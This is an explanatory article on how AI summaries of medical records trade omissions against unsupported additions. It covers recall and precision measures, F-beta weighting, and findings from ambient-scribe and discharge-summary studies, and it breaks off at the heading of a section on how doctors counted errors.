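# Omissions and unsupported additions in AI summaries of medical records: the trade-off between recall and precision

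## Omissions, unsupported additions and how they are measured

Hospitals and clinics now use large language models to draft parts of the medical record. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. When instructed to summarise a consultation transcript or the notes from a hospital stay, it produces a draft that a clinician can edit and sign. The appeal is that this could save clinicians time. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which desk work took up nearly half of their time.

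An AI summary of a medical record can leave out a fact that matters to the patient's care (an omission) or state something that the record does not support (an unsupported addition, which many studies call a hallucination). NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists both missing critical information and incorrect information among the clinical hazards of such tools. Reducing one of these errors sometimes increases the other, so a hospital that counts only one learns little about whether a summariser is safe.

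### The tasks and the source material

An ambient scribe is a product that listens to a consultation in the background and drafts a document from it, such as a summary or a letter (NHS England, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*). It works from a transcript of the speech and usually produces a note with fixed headings, often the "SOAP" headings: what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician finds (objective), the assessment and the plan. Notes vary a good deal in how much they condense the conversation. In the 45 inpatient rehabilitation sessions collected for *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the transcripts averaged 2,189 words and the therapists' own notes averaged 163, a ratio of about 13 to 1. In ACI-Bench, a public set of simulated and mostly general-medicine consultations,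 the ratio is only 2.5 to 1.

Emergency department summaries start from text that a clinician has already written. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo, on the full emergency note for each of 100 patients who had gone home from one San Francisco hospital. The median note was about 800 words long, and the median GPT-4 summary was 235. The researchers prompted the models to write a discharge summary using only information in the note.

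The brief hospital course is the section of a discharge summary that tells what happened during the stay. It is drawn from much longer notes. The 5,000 admissions that Lin and colleagues studied contained 2.9 million sentences of notes, or nearly 600 per stay. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafts these sections. Every morning it emailed physicians on one 24-bed unit a new draft for each patient, with one line on why the patient came in, an overview of the admission and a structured summary for each diagnosis.

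In chart review, clinicians read about a patient before seeing them, and they can use a summariser for part of this reading. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* is a randomised trial, with 284 outpatient clinicians, of a summariser offered by the health-record vendor Epic. According to a copy of the trial's registration on Tundra Space, either the software selects recent notes or the clinician selects them by hand, up to 24,000 characters or 30 notes. Penn Medicine's assistant searches more widely, covering notes, images and scanned documents across the chart, and returns its answer with citations, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Chart Hero* page.

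The model writes in the same way in all of these tasks. Software places the source and the instruction together in a prompt. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary ends. Williams and colleagues set the "temperature" of their models to zero, which makes the model take the most probable token each time. This loop has no step for listing the facts that ought to appear, and it does not compare finished sentences with the source unless a developer adds a separate step.

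Long records need a search step before summarization, because a whole chart may not fit in the prompt or may cost too much to process. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) traces omissions to two places. The search may fail to return the passage containing a fact, or the model may leave out a fact that the search returned. The omission looks the same to the reader in both cases.

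### What counts as an omission

During the Stanford pilot, one draft noted that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It did not mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, or that the oral antibiotics were preventive and related to another condition. Every statement about the switch was true, but a reader could still have concluded that the infection needed further treatment.

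An omission is a fact in the source that belongs in the summary but is missing from it. Deciding which facts belong is difficult. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, point out that summarising requires leaving things out, so a missing sentence is not in itself an error. Their reviewers, two clinicians for each consultation, marked a transcript sentence as omitted only if it was clinically relevant and absent from the note. Williams and colleagues likewise let the emergency physicians who reviewed the summaries judge which facts were relevant.

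Lin and colleagues define the salience of a source sentence as the probability that a clinician would include its content in the summary, given the rest of the record. An omission is then a salient sentence that the generated summary does not cover. To learn salience from past practice, they had a language model compare each source sentence with the hospital course that a clinician had written. Of the source sentences, 5.9% appeared there directly, 30.5% were indirectly related to something in the text, and 63.5% were unrelated. So most of a hospital record does not belong in its summary, and a summariser that dropped two sentences in three might still be working well.

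People do not agree perfectly on these judgements. When two internal medicine clinicians sorted 300 sentences into the same three categories, their weighted kappa was 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They were judging only whether an existing summary reflected each sentence, which is presumably easier than deciding whether it should have.

### False, absent from the source, or merely unwanted

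An unsupported addition is a claim in the summary that the source does not support. A claim is one statement that a reader can check separately, such as a drug with its dose. For example, one of GPT-4's emergency summaries included follow-up appointments with rheumatology and neurology that the original note did not mention.

Reviewers often group several problems as unsupported additions, though they deserve different treatment. One is a false claim, as when another of the emergency summaries reported a positive result for a HINTS examination, a bedside test of eye movements that helps to tell a stroke from an inner-ear disorder, but the note recorded a negative one. Williams and colleagues called this an inaccuracy because the note contained the correct value, and used "hallucination" only for fabricated content whose correct value was not in the note. Both count as unsupported additions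 here.

A claim can also be true of the patient but have no basis in the source. The reviewers counted seven cases in which GPT-4 supplied advice on when to return to the emergency department although the visible part of the note had none. Some of those patients may well have received that advice in person, but a reader who has only the note and the summary cannot tell. In *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization*, Shing, Shivade and colleagues (2021) call a summary faithful if it contains nothing from outside the source, whereas a factual summary may add outside information as long as it is correct. They argue that faithfulness matters far more in medicine, since a clinician cannot trace a correct guess to any evidence.

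A summary can also include claims that the source supports but the reader does not want. An example is a normal childhood vaccination history copied accurately into the summary of an adult's hip operation. It takes time to read and may make something more important harder to find, but it does not misrepresent the patient.

Published studies define hallucination differently. The scoping review *Large language models in healthcare* lists clinically consequential omission as a type of hallucination. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines hallucination as content that a reference text neither contains nor entails, so a statement could count as a hallucination even if it is true and appears in the patient's record. Asgari and colleagues also grade errors by severity, which is useful under any definition. They classify an error as major if it could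 change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise.

### Recall and two kinds of precision

Three ratios describe most of what the experiments measure.

- Recall is the share of the facts belonging in the summary that the summary states.
- Support precision is the share of the summary's claims that the source supports.
- Relevance precision is the share of the summary's claims that are both supported and wanted.

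Omissions lower recall. Unsupported additions lower both support precision and relevance precision, while supported but unwanted claims lower only relevance precision. A summary that copied the entire record would have perfect recall and support precision but would be too long to use.

Calculating recall requires deciding what a summary should include, and the usual standard is a summary written by a clinician, called the reference summary. Shing and colleagues draw the source documents, the reference summary and the generated summary as three overlapping circles, with a letter for each region. Region C, where all three overlap, contains what the system got right. Region B contains the omissions, which are facts found in the source and the reference but not in the generated summary. Content in the generated summary that is not in the source falls in region F if it is also in the reference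 and in region G if it is not.

They build two measures from these regions. Faithfulness-adjusted precision is C divided by the whole generated summary, which is the same as relevance precision. Faithfulness-adjusted recall is C divided by B + C. This denominator excludes anything in the reference that the source does not contain, so a system is not penalized for omitting it. A further measure, the incorrect hallucination rate, is G divided by the whole generated summary.

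Shing and colleagues estimated the size of each region by using software to extract medical terms and then comparing the resulting sets. This method is fast but captures meaning only crudely. It would probably match "HINTS positive" with "HINTS negative", because both contain the term for the examination.

A single score that combines precision and recall makes it possible to rank systems. The standard one is the F-beta score:

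F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Recall and precision count equally when β is 1. Higher values favour recall, and lower values favour precision. Shing and colleagues set β at 3 because they considered missing content worse than over-extraction, which leaves a clinician with irrelevant material to ignore or delete.

That reason fits supported but unwanted material very well, but it fits invented material less well. A clinician can quickly skip an irrelevant vaccination history, but an invented neurology appointment looks like any other line of the plan, and C divided by the generated summary penalises the two equally. The separate hallucination rate partly corrects this.

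### Scoring by claims

Comparing medical terms misses the difference between a murmur and an unchanged murmur. *DOCLENS* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares whole statements instead. GPT-4 first splits the reference into short claims, each meant to hold one fact. An evaluator, which can be a language model or a smaller model trained to judge whether one text implies another, then decides whether the generated text entails each claim. Claim recall is the share of claims judged to be entailed. Claim precision is calculated the same way, but with claims from the generated text checked against the reference.

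One of their examples shows how strict this can be. The reference for a physical examination yields three claims, which are that the lungs are clear, with no wheezes or other added sounds; that there is an unchanged grade 2/6 systolic murmur; and that the abdomen has no masses or tenderness. One generated note records clear lungs, an unchanged murmur with its grade, and an abdomen without tenderness or pain. Medical experts credited it with two of the three claims because it doesn't mention masses. A second, bulleted note includes the full lung findings, the murmur with its grade, and no abdominal tenderness. It scored one out of three because it omits both that the murmur is unchanged and that there are no masses. GPT-4's scores matched the experts' on both notes, but Mistral, an open-weight model, gave the second note full marks.

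The scores also depend on how finely the text is split into claims. If "unchanged" and "no masses" counted as separate claims, the reference would have five claims, and the two notes would score four and three out of five. The notes would rank in the same order, but the gap in recall would shrink from 0.33 to 0.20, which is a reason to be cautious when comparing recall figures from studies that split their text differently.

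Claim recall tracks expert opinion better than older measures. Xie and colleagues chose pairs of generated notes that claim recall and ROUGE-L recall, a measure of shared word sequences, ranked in opposite order. They then asked medical experts how complete each note was. For examination sections, the rank correlation with the experts was 0.79 for claim recall and 0.33 for ROUGE-L. For assessment and plan sections, it was 0.73 and −0.39. Because the measures disagreed on these pairs, the figures show which to trust when they conflict, but are weaker evidence of how either performs on ordinary notes.

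DocLens has two further scores for systems that cite their source. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support. Citation recall is similar to support precision but stricter, because a true statement fails if it cites the wrong passage.

### When the reference is the wrong standard

Claim precision compares the generated summary with the reference, not with the source. Xie and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the reference contains only salient information. The measure counts claims in region F of the three circles as correct because they appear in the clinician's reference, even though the source lacks them. It does not count a claim as correct if the source supports it but the clinician chose not to record it. A low score may therefore mean that the system invented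 claims, or only that the clinician wrote a brief reference.

Hossain and colleagues had models revise draft therapy notes to add missing content, and claim precision against the therapists' notes fell from 26.3% to 22.0% on average. This fall overstates how much the models fabricated, because when the researchers used a model to check 4,703 of the added claims against the transcripts, it found support for 75%. The remaining quarter may be invented, or the checking model may have missed the evidence in a long transcript. The researchers could not distinguish between these two explanations.

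Recall has the opposite problem, because 475 of the 862 claims in the therapists' notes had no support in the recorded conversation, according to a majority vote of five language models. Therapists write down what they see, such as how a patient walks and how much help they need. One model, Qwen3-235B, recovered 64% of the claims that the transcript supported and 17% of those it did not. Its overall recall of about 39% therefore greatly understates how well it summarised the conversation.

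Reference summaries written by clinicians can also differ from their sources. In *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, Adams (2024) found that about 40% of the medical entities in clinicians' summaries were absent from the source notes. The benchmark study *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an audit of 98 clinician reference notes for consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with 7 to 11 discrepancies each. A sound evaluation needs the source to check whether a claim is supported, and human judgement, from either a reference summary or a reviewer, to decide whether the claim belongs in the summary.

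### Two summaries of the same record

Suppose a panel of clinicians has decided that twenty facts belong in one patient's summary. Summary A is cautious and makes 14 claims, all supported and wanted. Summary B makes 22 claims, of which 18 are supported and wanted, 2 are supported but unwanted, and 2 are unsupported. Each wanted claim states one of the twenty facts.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
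| Claims made | 14 | 22 |
| Omissions | 6 | 2 |
| Unsupported additions | 0 | 2 |
| Recall | 14/20 = 0.70 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| Support precision | 14/14 = 1.00 | 20/22 = 0.91 |
| Relevance precision | 14/14 = 1.00 | 18/22 = 0.82 |
| F0.5 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| F3 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The F scores in the table use relevance precision. Summary B has four fewer omissions than summary A, but two more unsupported additions and two more unnecessary claims. Changing only β changes which summary scores higher. A scores higher at β = 0.5, while B scores higher at β = 1 and, by a wide margin, at β = 3.

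Rewriting the formula in counts shows what β does. Let h be the number of supported and wanted claims, o the number of omissions, and s the number of surplus claims, meaning those that are unsupported or unwanted. Then

F-beta = (1 + β²) × h ÷ ((1 + β²) × h + β² × o + s)

The denominator weights each omission by β² and each surplus claim by 1. Shing and colleagues describe β = 3 as making recall three times as important as precision, but it makes each omission count nine times as much as each surplus claim. At β = 0.5, one surplus claim counts as much as four omissions. A and B score equally when β² is 0.7, or β is about 0.84, so anyone who considers an omission at least as bad as a surplus claim will choose B.

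The same reversal appears in Shing and colleagues' results for the brief hospital course. One of their systems copied sentences out of the notes and had a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 69.7%. Another selected sentences and then rewrote them, with a precision of 37.4% and a recall of 26.8%. The copying system scored much higher on F3 (51.4 against 27.6), but the rewriting system scored higher on F1 (31.2 against 25.1, calculated from the published precision and recall). Because the copying system only reproduced source text, its low precision reflects material that the reference did not include rather than invention, so a high β is easy to defend in this case.

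Favoring recall is harder to defend when the extra content may include inventions, because the right weight then depends on what the errors are. Two of the omissions in Williams and colleagues' emergency summaries were the activation of the hospital's stroke team and an eye pressure measurement, and the reviewing physician judged that either could lead to permanent harm. Another summary invented a stroke as the cause of a patient's vertigo when the diagnosis was migraine, and the physician rated that error's potential for harm higher still. B is clearly the better summary if the four facts it recovers include the stroke team and its two inventions are routine advice to see a family doctor, but A is better if B recovers four minor skin findings and invents a stroke. F-beta gives the same scores in both cases because it counts every fact equally.

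Studies of many errors differ on whether omissions or unsupported additions are more harmful. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations more likely than omissions to be major, whereas in Williams and colleagues' study omissions had a somewhat higher mean harm score than fabricated statements. Reviewers can also disagree about a single error. The physician who received the Stanford draft with the missing antibiotic course rated it likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers found that it posed no risk.

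Hossain and colleagues defend a preference for recall by arguing that a clinician can see a wrong statement and delete it, but has to reconstruct the encounter from memory to notice that something is missing. Roberts and colleagues make a similar case. They report that all eight clinicians interviewed so far in one continuing study raised hallucinations as a concern, while none had given serious thought to omissions until the interviewer asked. They also concede that readers seldom follow the links that tools provide for checking a claim against its source. Choosing a high β assumes that the reader will find and delete false statements, which remain in the record if nobody checks the draft. Shing and colleagues presented their β of 3 as a starting point and planned to explore other values with clinicians.

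## Why covering more of the record can add unsupported content

A summariser that only copies sentences can cover more of a record without inventing anything. Shing and colleagues tested two such systems on seven sections of the discharge summary. On the history of the present illness, one of them captured 88.8% of the medical terms that belonged in the section. But only 27.6% of the terms in its output belonged there, because the component that controlled when to stop copying tended to stop too late.

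Rewriting each copied sentence made the output more relevant but introduced errors. In one published example of a past medical history, the copying system listed medications that did not belong in the section, then correctly gave the patient's baseline creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, as 1.3. The rewriting system left out the medications but changed the creatinine to 1.5.

Copying can also mislead, because a sentence may depend on its context. "Continue intravenous antibiotics" may be right on the second day of a stay but wrong in a summary written on the ninth. Still, higher recall does not require unsupported additions. When both increase together, the link must come from how the system writes or how people score it. There are several such links, and they call for different remedies.

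### Claims that are less likely to be right

Suppose a system could rank every claim it might make by p, the probability that the source supports the claim and the reader wants it. The claims at the top are nearly certain, but to cover more of the record, the system has to include more doubtful claims from further down. The scoring rule determines how far down the system should go to get the best score.

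The previous section gave the F-beta score in counts as F = (1 + β²) × h ÷ D, where D is (1 + β²) × h + β² × o + s. Now add one claim to a summary with h supported and wanted claims, o omissions and s surplus claims. If the new claim is right, h rises by 1 and o falls by 1, so D rises by (1 + β²) − β², which is 1. If it is wrong or unwanted, s rises by 1, and D again rises by 1. The expected value of h rises by p. The expected new score is therefore

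(1 + β²) × (h + p) ÷ (D + 1)

This is higher than the old score when p × D is greater than h, which is the same as

p > F ÷ (1 + β²)

The rule of inclusion can also be stated in terms of consequences. If a right claim brings benefit b and a wrong one does harm c, adding the claim helps on average when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, or

p > c ÷ (b + c)

Setting the two thresholds equal gives the ratio of harm to benefit that each value of β implies. For a summary that already scores 0.8:

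| β | Lowest p worth including | Implied harm of a wrong claim, relative to the benefit of a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The rule explains why summaries A and B, the two invented examples in the previous section, switched ranks. B has eight more claims than A, and four of the eight are supported and wanted, so their average p is 0.5. A's threshold is 0.74 at β = 0.5 and 0.41 at β = 1, so adding the eight claims lowers the score at β = 0.5 and raises it at β = 1.

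Since F cannot exceed 1, the threshold for including a claim at β = 3 never exceeds 0.10. A system tuned to F3 therefore gains by including any claim with a better than one-in-ten chance of being right, however good the summary already is. If the system writes its own sentences, some of the wrong claims may be invented.

One advantage of the version with b and c is that the values can differ from claim to claim. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording, but the scribe's note listed a definite aspirin allergy. This could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Missing a real allergy would also be dangerous, so b and c are both large, and neither including nor omitting the claim is very satisfactory. Writing that the answer was inaudible would have been accurate and more useful than either.

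Summarisers do not normally calculate p for whole claims, but a prompt that asks for more detail, or training that rewards recall, can have much the same effect as lowering the threshold.

There is good experimental evidence from a different task, writing biographies, that the additional claims in a longer text are less reliable. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, and used software to check each fact against Wikipedia and Google search results. About 94.5% of the facts were correct at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. If the number of facts grew in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5% of the facts in the last 400 words were correct. That is lower than in the first 100 words but well above every threshold in the table, so on these figures a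 longer biography would usually score better if the reader wanted the extra facts.

The researchers then tested three explanations for the decline:

- **Early errors might cause later ones.** They falsified the first sentence of each biography and had the model continue from it. The later sentences were 91.2% correct, compared with 90.8% when the first sentence was left alone.
- **Long text might itself make the model less accurate.** They fixed the length of a section on the person's career and varied the length of the section before it. The career section stayed about 92.5% correct.
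- **The model might run out of facts it had learned reliably.** They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Accuracy was between 2.3 and 2.9 points higher with two topics.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that running out of reliable facts was the main cause. But GPT-4o wrote the biographies from memory, whereas a summariser has the record in its prompt. With nearly 600 sentences of notes from a hospital stay, a summariser will run out of relevant facts long before it runs out of supported ones, so a longer summary should lose relevance precision first. Running out of supported facts is more plausible when the source is short, for example when a template requires a full page about a five-minute call.

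### More claims, and errors late in the text

A longer summary is more likely to contain an unsupported addition even if each claim is as reliable as before. If 2% of claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one in a summary of n claims is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is 33% with 20 claims and 55% with 40, although support precision is 98% in both cases. Keeping the probability at 33% with 40 claims would require halving the error rate to 1%. If errors cluster in particular summaries, the probabilities are lower. Counting summaries with at least one error therefore tends to favour shorter summaries, while counting errors per claim does not.

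The error rate may also rise towards the end of a long summary. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four fairly small models summarise Wikipedia articles, and also tested one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, on scientific papers and government reports. They split each summary into small facts and used another model to score how strongly the source implied each fact, from 0 to 1. In Llama's longest Wikipedia summaries, of up to 2,000 words, the average score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the text to 0.61 in the last.

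This pattern does not seem to be a general feature of summaries. In human-written summaries of news articles, the scores dipped in the middle and then recovered. Scores for Mistral 7B's summaries often did not fall at the end either. Yang and colleagues found that Llama gave more weight to text it had already generated when writing its last sentence, while Mistral gave that text similar weight throughout. They suggest that this shift away from the source contributes to the errors, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a cause.

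When Llama summarised the source in pieces and then merged the results, the gap between the last fifth and the rest fell from 10.3 points to 2.0. This fits the explanation about attention, but it also fits the finding that moving to fresh material helps. The scoring model compared each fact with only one part of the source at a time, so it could have given a low score to a closing sentence that correctly combined several parts.

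The clinical evidence on length is weaker. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) studied 103 summaries of data that patients had entered in a cancer-care app made by the researchers' own company. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to score the summaries, rated their completeness and faithfulness. Longer summaries tended to score higher for completeness, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.44. The correlations between length and faithfulness were between −0.08 and −0.13, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

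That result is consistent with the arithmetic above, since a constant error rate would leave the average score flat while the number of errors grew. But the completeness scores are doubtful, because the researchers read the low-scoring summaries and found that most had lost marks for not repeating the patient's name after the first sentence. The correlation between completeness and faithfulness was 0.26, so more complete summaries also tended to be more faithful. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as a potential trade-off, but a trade-off would give a negative correlation.

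If longer summaries contain more errors, a word limit should reduce them. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, had models summarise 100 Arabic articles with and without a 50-word limit, and five LLM judges marked each summary as accurate or inaccurate. The share marked inaccurate was 7.20% without the limit and 5.04% with it.

When Jais-70B acted as a judge, the share of summaries it marked as unfaithful rose from 15.67% to 18.2% under the limit. Other models wrote most of those summaries. The paper also reports this rise as Jais-70B itself becoming worse, but Jais-70B wrote no summaries under the limit. The five models that wrote summaries under the limit all improved.

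There is reason to doubt this improvement, because almost all of it comes from one judge. For those five models, the share of summaries that the Llama judge marked unfaithful fell from 13.4% to 2.2%, while the other four judges' averages each moved by less than one percentage point. Even if the improvement is real, it could come from shorter summaries making fewer claims. At a constant error rate, about 30% fewer claims would be enough to reduce unfaithful summaries by 30%. Alotaibi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave testing how much useful content the word limit removes to future work. A hospital would need to know that before adopting a limit, since it could reduce unsupported additions but increase omissions.

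### Headings with no answer in the source

The standard headings of a clinical note can call for information that the source does not contain. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same consultations through three commercial ambient scribes in *One note in three*. Two of the products wrote physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note had a physical examination section that described the patient's rash.

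The researchers recorded 42 findings of this kind in ten consultations. Different searches often found the same error, so they estimate that there were about 13 distinct errors. They could not calculate a rate because they had no reliable label showing which of the other consultations were remote.

Much of the content in these sections came from what the patient had said about symptoms, which the scribes recorded as the clinician's observations. A later reader will usually give more weight to an examination than to a description over the telephone, and may decide that nobody needs to examine the patient again. In another case, a temperature that a patient had taken at home appeared among the measured vital signs, with its value garbled to 13.7°C.

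Models probably add unsupported content because they tend to write the text most likely to come next. In a typical template, vital signs and physical findings go under the "objective" heading, and almost every note that a model has learned from has an examination there. A model is therefore likely to describe an examination even if none took place. Shing and colleagues saw something similar with the family history section, which clinicians had often left blank in the source notes. The most common invention of two of their systems was the phrase "no family history", sometimes followed by a condition that the notes did not mention.

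A model may also fill in a single missing detail with unsupported content. Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, used Llama 3 to write German discharge summaries for 25 patients who had undergone pancreatic surgery in Heidelberg. A summary would normally give the date when the patient first came to the clinic, but the model's input did not include it. The model often used the date of first diagnosis instead, and in half of the cases the date was wrong. When the researchers supplied the correct date, the model used it. They also told the model that it could write "MISSING" where information was absent, but this did not noticeably improve the test summary they tried it on.

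Headings reduce omissions when the source has the answer, because they prompt a model to include facts it might otherwise leave out. Suppose a clinic sees 80 patients in person and 20 by telephone. An AI scribe that always completes the examination section might cover all 80 examinations and invent 20 more. A scribe that completes the section only when someone describes a finding very clearly might invent none but miss several real examinations. Software that could identify the telephone consultations could remove the heading from those notes and avoid both problems.

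### Compression, inference and negation

Shortening a record usually means joining facts, and the connection can be a new claim. One of the German summaries presented the removal of a surgical drain as treatment for a lymphatic fistula, a leak of lymph fluid. The patient's data included both the fistula and the removal of the drain, but the removal was a routine part of recovery. The number of possible connections grows quickly as a summary includes more facts. Ten facts make 45 pairs, and joining any pair with a word such as "because", "after" or "despite" makes a claim about how the two facts are related.

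A model can also make a wrong inference when only one fact is involved. In a third of the German summaries, the model miscalculated the patient's age, sometimes by several years. In ten summaries, it described a normal number of bowel movements as abnormal. Ahmad and colleagues read all 23 summaries that their judge had marked down for faithfulness and found few fabrications. More often, a symptom was described as improving or resolved without support in the data, or a chemotherapy appointment was described as "upcoming" after it had taken place. Their judge was not entirely reliable, since it marked down one summary for giving a date as 21 November without the year.

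A summary can also make a statement more definite than the original. In the consultations that Fox and colleagues studied, summaries recorded an ECG (a heart tracing) that the patient still had to arrange with reception as performed in clinic that day, and a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. Each summary is shorter than an accurate one would be, because words such as "consider", "possibly" and "if it gets worse" are easy to drop, even though they carry much of the meaning of a medical plan.

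Negative findings are a particular problem because they need their own evidence. A record that doesn't mention a leg ultrasound is not evidence that the patient had one with a normal result. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) gives ["leg ultrasound negative"] as an example of a finding that can appear in a summary without support.

 The same paper counts such a finding as a hallucination even though it reports nothing wrong with the patient.

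Scoring can encourage unsupported additions. The examination note in the previous section lost credit for leaving out "no masses", and it could have earned that credit by including the words, whether or not the clinician had checked for masses. It is also easy for a note to record a finding as absent when it was present. One patient in the scribe study reported inflamed knees, and the clinician found swelling and redness, but the note said the patient denied both.

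A word limit should reduce errors by reducing the number of claims in a summary, but it also makes each sentence combine more of the record, which can introduce errors. A model imitating the rehabilitation therapists' notes would have to merge or discard far more than one imitating the notes in ACI-Bench, which are much less condensed. The net effect probably depends on whether the system shortens a summary by dropping whole facts or by merging them.

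### Reference summaries with facts the source lacks

Clinicians' summaries sometimes include information that is not in the material the model receives. One reference summary in Shing and colleagues' study listed stable angina in the patient's past medical history. None of the study's systems included it, and they could only have done so by guessing, because the earlier notes did not mention angina.

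A system that never goes beyond the source cannot have a recall higher than the share of reference facts that the source supports. In the rehabilitation study, this limit was about 45%. Qwen3-235B's recall was below that, but according to the checking models, about a quarter of the therapists' claims that it matched (roughly 81 of 329) had no basis in the transcript. Some of these may be reasonable inferences or mistakes by the checkers, but ordinary recall counts a lucky guess the same as a fact in the source.

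Ganzinger and colleagues measured this gap for ten randomly chosen discharge summaries. About 46% of the physicians' text, counted in characters, was missing from the structured data given to the model. The figure is rough because a change of wording counts the same as a missing complication. Some of the missing material was probably in handwritten or scanned documents, and some was the physician's own synthesis.

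Llama 3's inventions filled at most part of the gap. Its section on treatment and the hospital course averaged 886 characters, compared with 2,047 in the physicians' versions, and the researchers counted five hallucinations across four of the 25 summaries. The model also left out much that was in the data, including information on smoking and drinking in about three-quarters of the summaries. Better selection could have corrected those omissions but could not have supplied the 46% missing from the data.

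*FactsR* (Hansen, Krogsbøll and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers supplied facts that an AI system had missed. The system, from the scribe company Corti, extracts short facts during a consultation, checks and revises each one, and writes the note from the resulting list. The researchers tested it on 57 mock primary-care consultations, each with a note written by a physician. To simulate a clinician editing the list, they deleted facts that did not match the physician's note (an average of 6.3 per consultation), then added statements from that note that the list lacked (an average of 4.1).

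| Note written from | Completeness | Conciseness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript, in one pass | 0.802 | 0.851 | 0.971 |
| The FactsR list | 0.814 | 0.878 | 0.922 |
| The list after deletions | 0.821 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| The list after deletions and additions | 0.931 | 0.948 | 0.914 |

Groundedness is the share of the generated note's statements that the transcript supports, and conciseness is the share that also appear in the physician's note. Completeness is the share of the physician's note that the generated note covers, adjusted upwards because the transcript supports only 92.2% of what the physicians wrote.

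Adding the physicians' statements raised completeness from 0.821 to 0.931 and lowered groundedness from 0.946 to 0.914. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain is circular, because the additions came from the same notes they used for scoring. Some of the additions were probably in the transcript, although the paper describes them as absent from it. Without the adjustment, coverage of the physicians' notes rose by about 10 percentage points, but only 7.8% of the physicians' statements lacked support in the transcript. Some of the additions must therefore have been ordinary omissions that FactsR had failed to extract.

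The fall in groundedness does not mean that the final notes were worse, because in practice the extra statements would come from a clinician who had examined the patient or read the chart. If a model produced the same statements from the transcript alone, they would be guesses, but its note would get the same groundedness score because the score is based only on the transcript.

The deletions improved all three scores. The facts that physicians would have left out were also less likely to have support in the transcript. Removing claims with a low p can therefore improve precision without losing recall, if the system can identify them. In this experiment, that information came from the physician's note.

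### What a better model would change

A better model can weaken the trade-off by separating right claims from wrong ones more clearly. Suppose five of ten doubtful claims are right. A weak model gives all ten a probability of 0.5, so it can either include them all and make five false statements or leave them all out and omit five facts. A stronger model gives five claims a probability of 0.9 and the other five 0.1. If these probabilities are accurate, a summary that includes only the first five will have, on average, half a false statement and half an omission, for a total of one error instead of five. The choice of β also matters much less, because few claims have probabilities near the threshold.

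Better models should also make fewer mistakes with dates, negation and cause, since the source usually contains enough information to get these right. Some of these mistakes can be prevented without a new model. For example, Ganzinger and colleagues suggest calculating the patient's age in ordinary software and including it in the data. A lower error rate also makes long summaries safer, but the probability of at least one error still rises with the number of claims unless the rate is zero.

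Better models can only partly solve the problem of unsuitable headings. A capable model can recognise a telephone call and write that no examination took place, but the template has to allow that answer and the scoring must not count it as an omission. Fox and colleagues collected most of their notes in August 2026, so commercial scribes were still recording examinations that had not taken place until recently.

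No model can recover a fact that is absent from its source and does not follow from anything in it. An inaudible answer, an unspoken examination finding or a handwritten note that nobody scanned will stay missing until someone supplies it. If the reference includes such facts, a more capable model may only get better at guessing them, and its recall will improve for the wrong reason. A model also cannot settle what belongs in a summary when clinicians disagree. The useful changes here are to give the system more of the record, ask the clinician for what is missing, or stop counting the gap as an omission by the summariser.

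## What changing the prompt did to both kinds of error

Rewording a prompt costs much less than training a new model, so developers often try it first when a summariser makes mistakes. Asgari and colleagues tested how rewording affected omissions and unsupported additions in the same notes. Some changes greatly reduced omissions with no clear rise in unsupported additions, and one made both errors much worse. Only one comparison looks like a trade-off, and it is based on a handful of errors.

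All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company that sells an ambient scribe, and they started with the prompts its product used at the time. They used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the error rates are out of date. TORTUS's *CREOLA*, the company's account of the study, acknowledges that newer models probably make fewer errors. The comparisons between prompts are still informative because the model and its settings stayed the same while the instructions changed.

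### How doctors counted the errors

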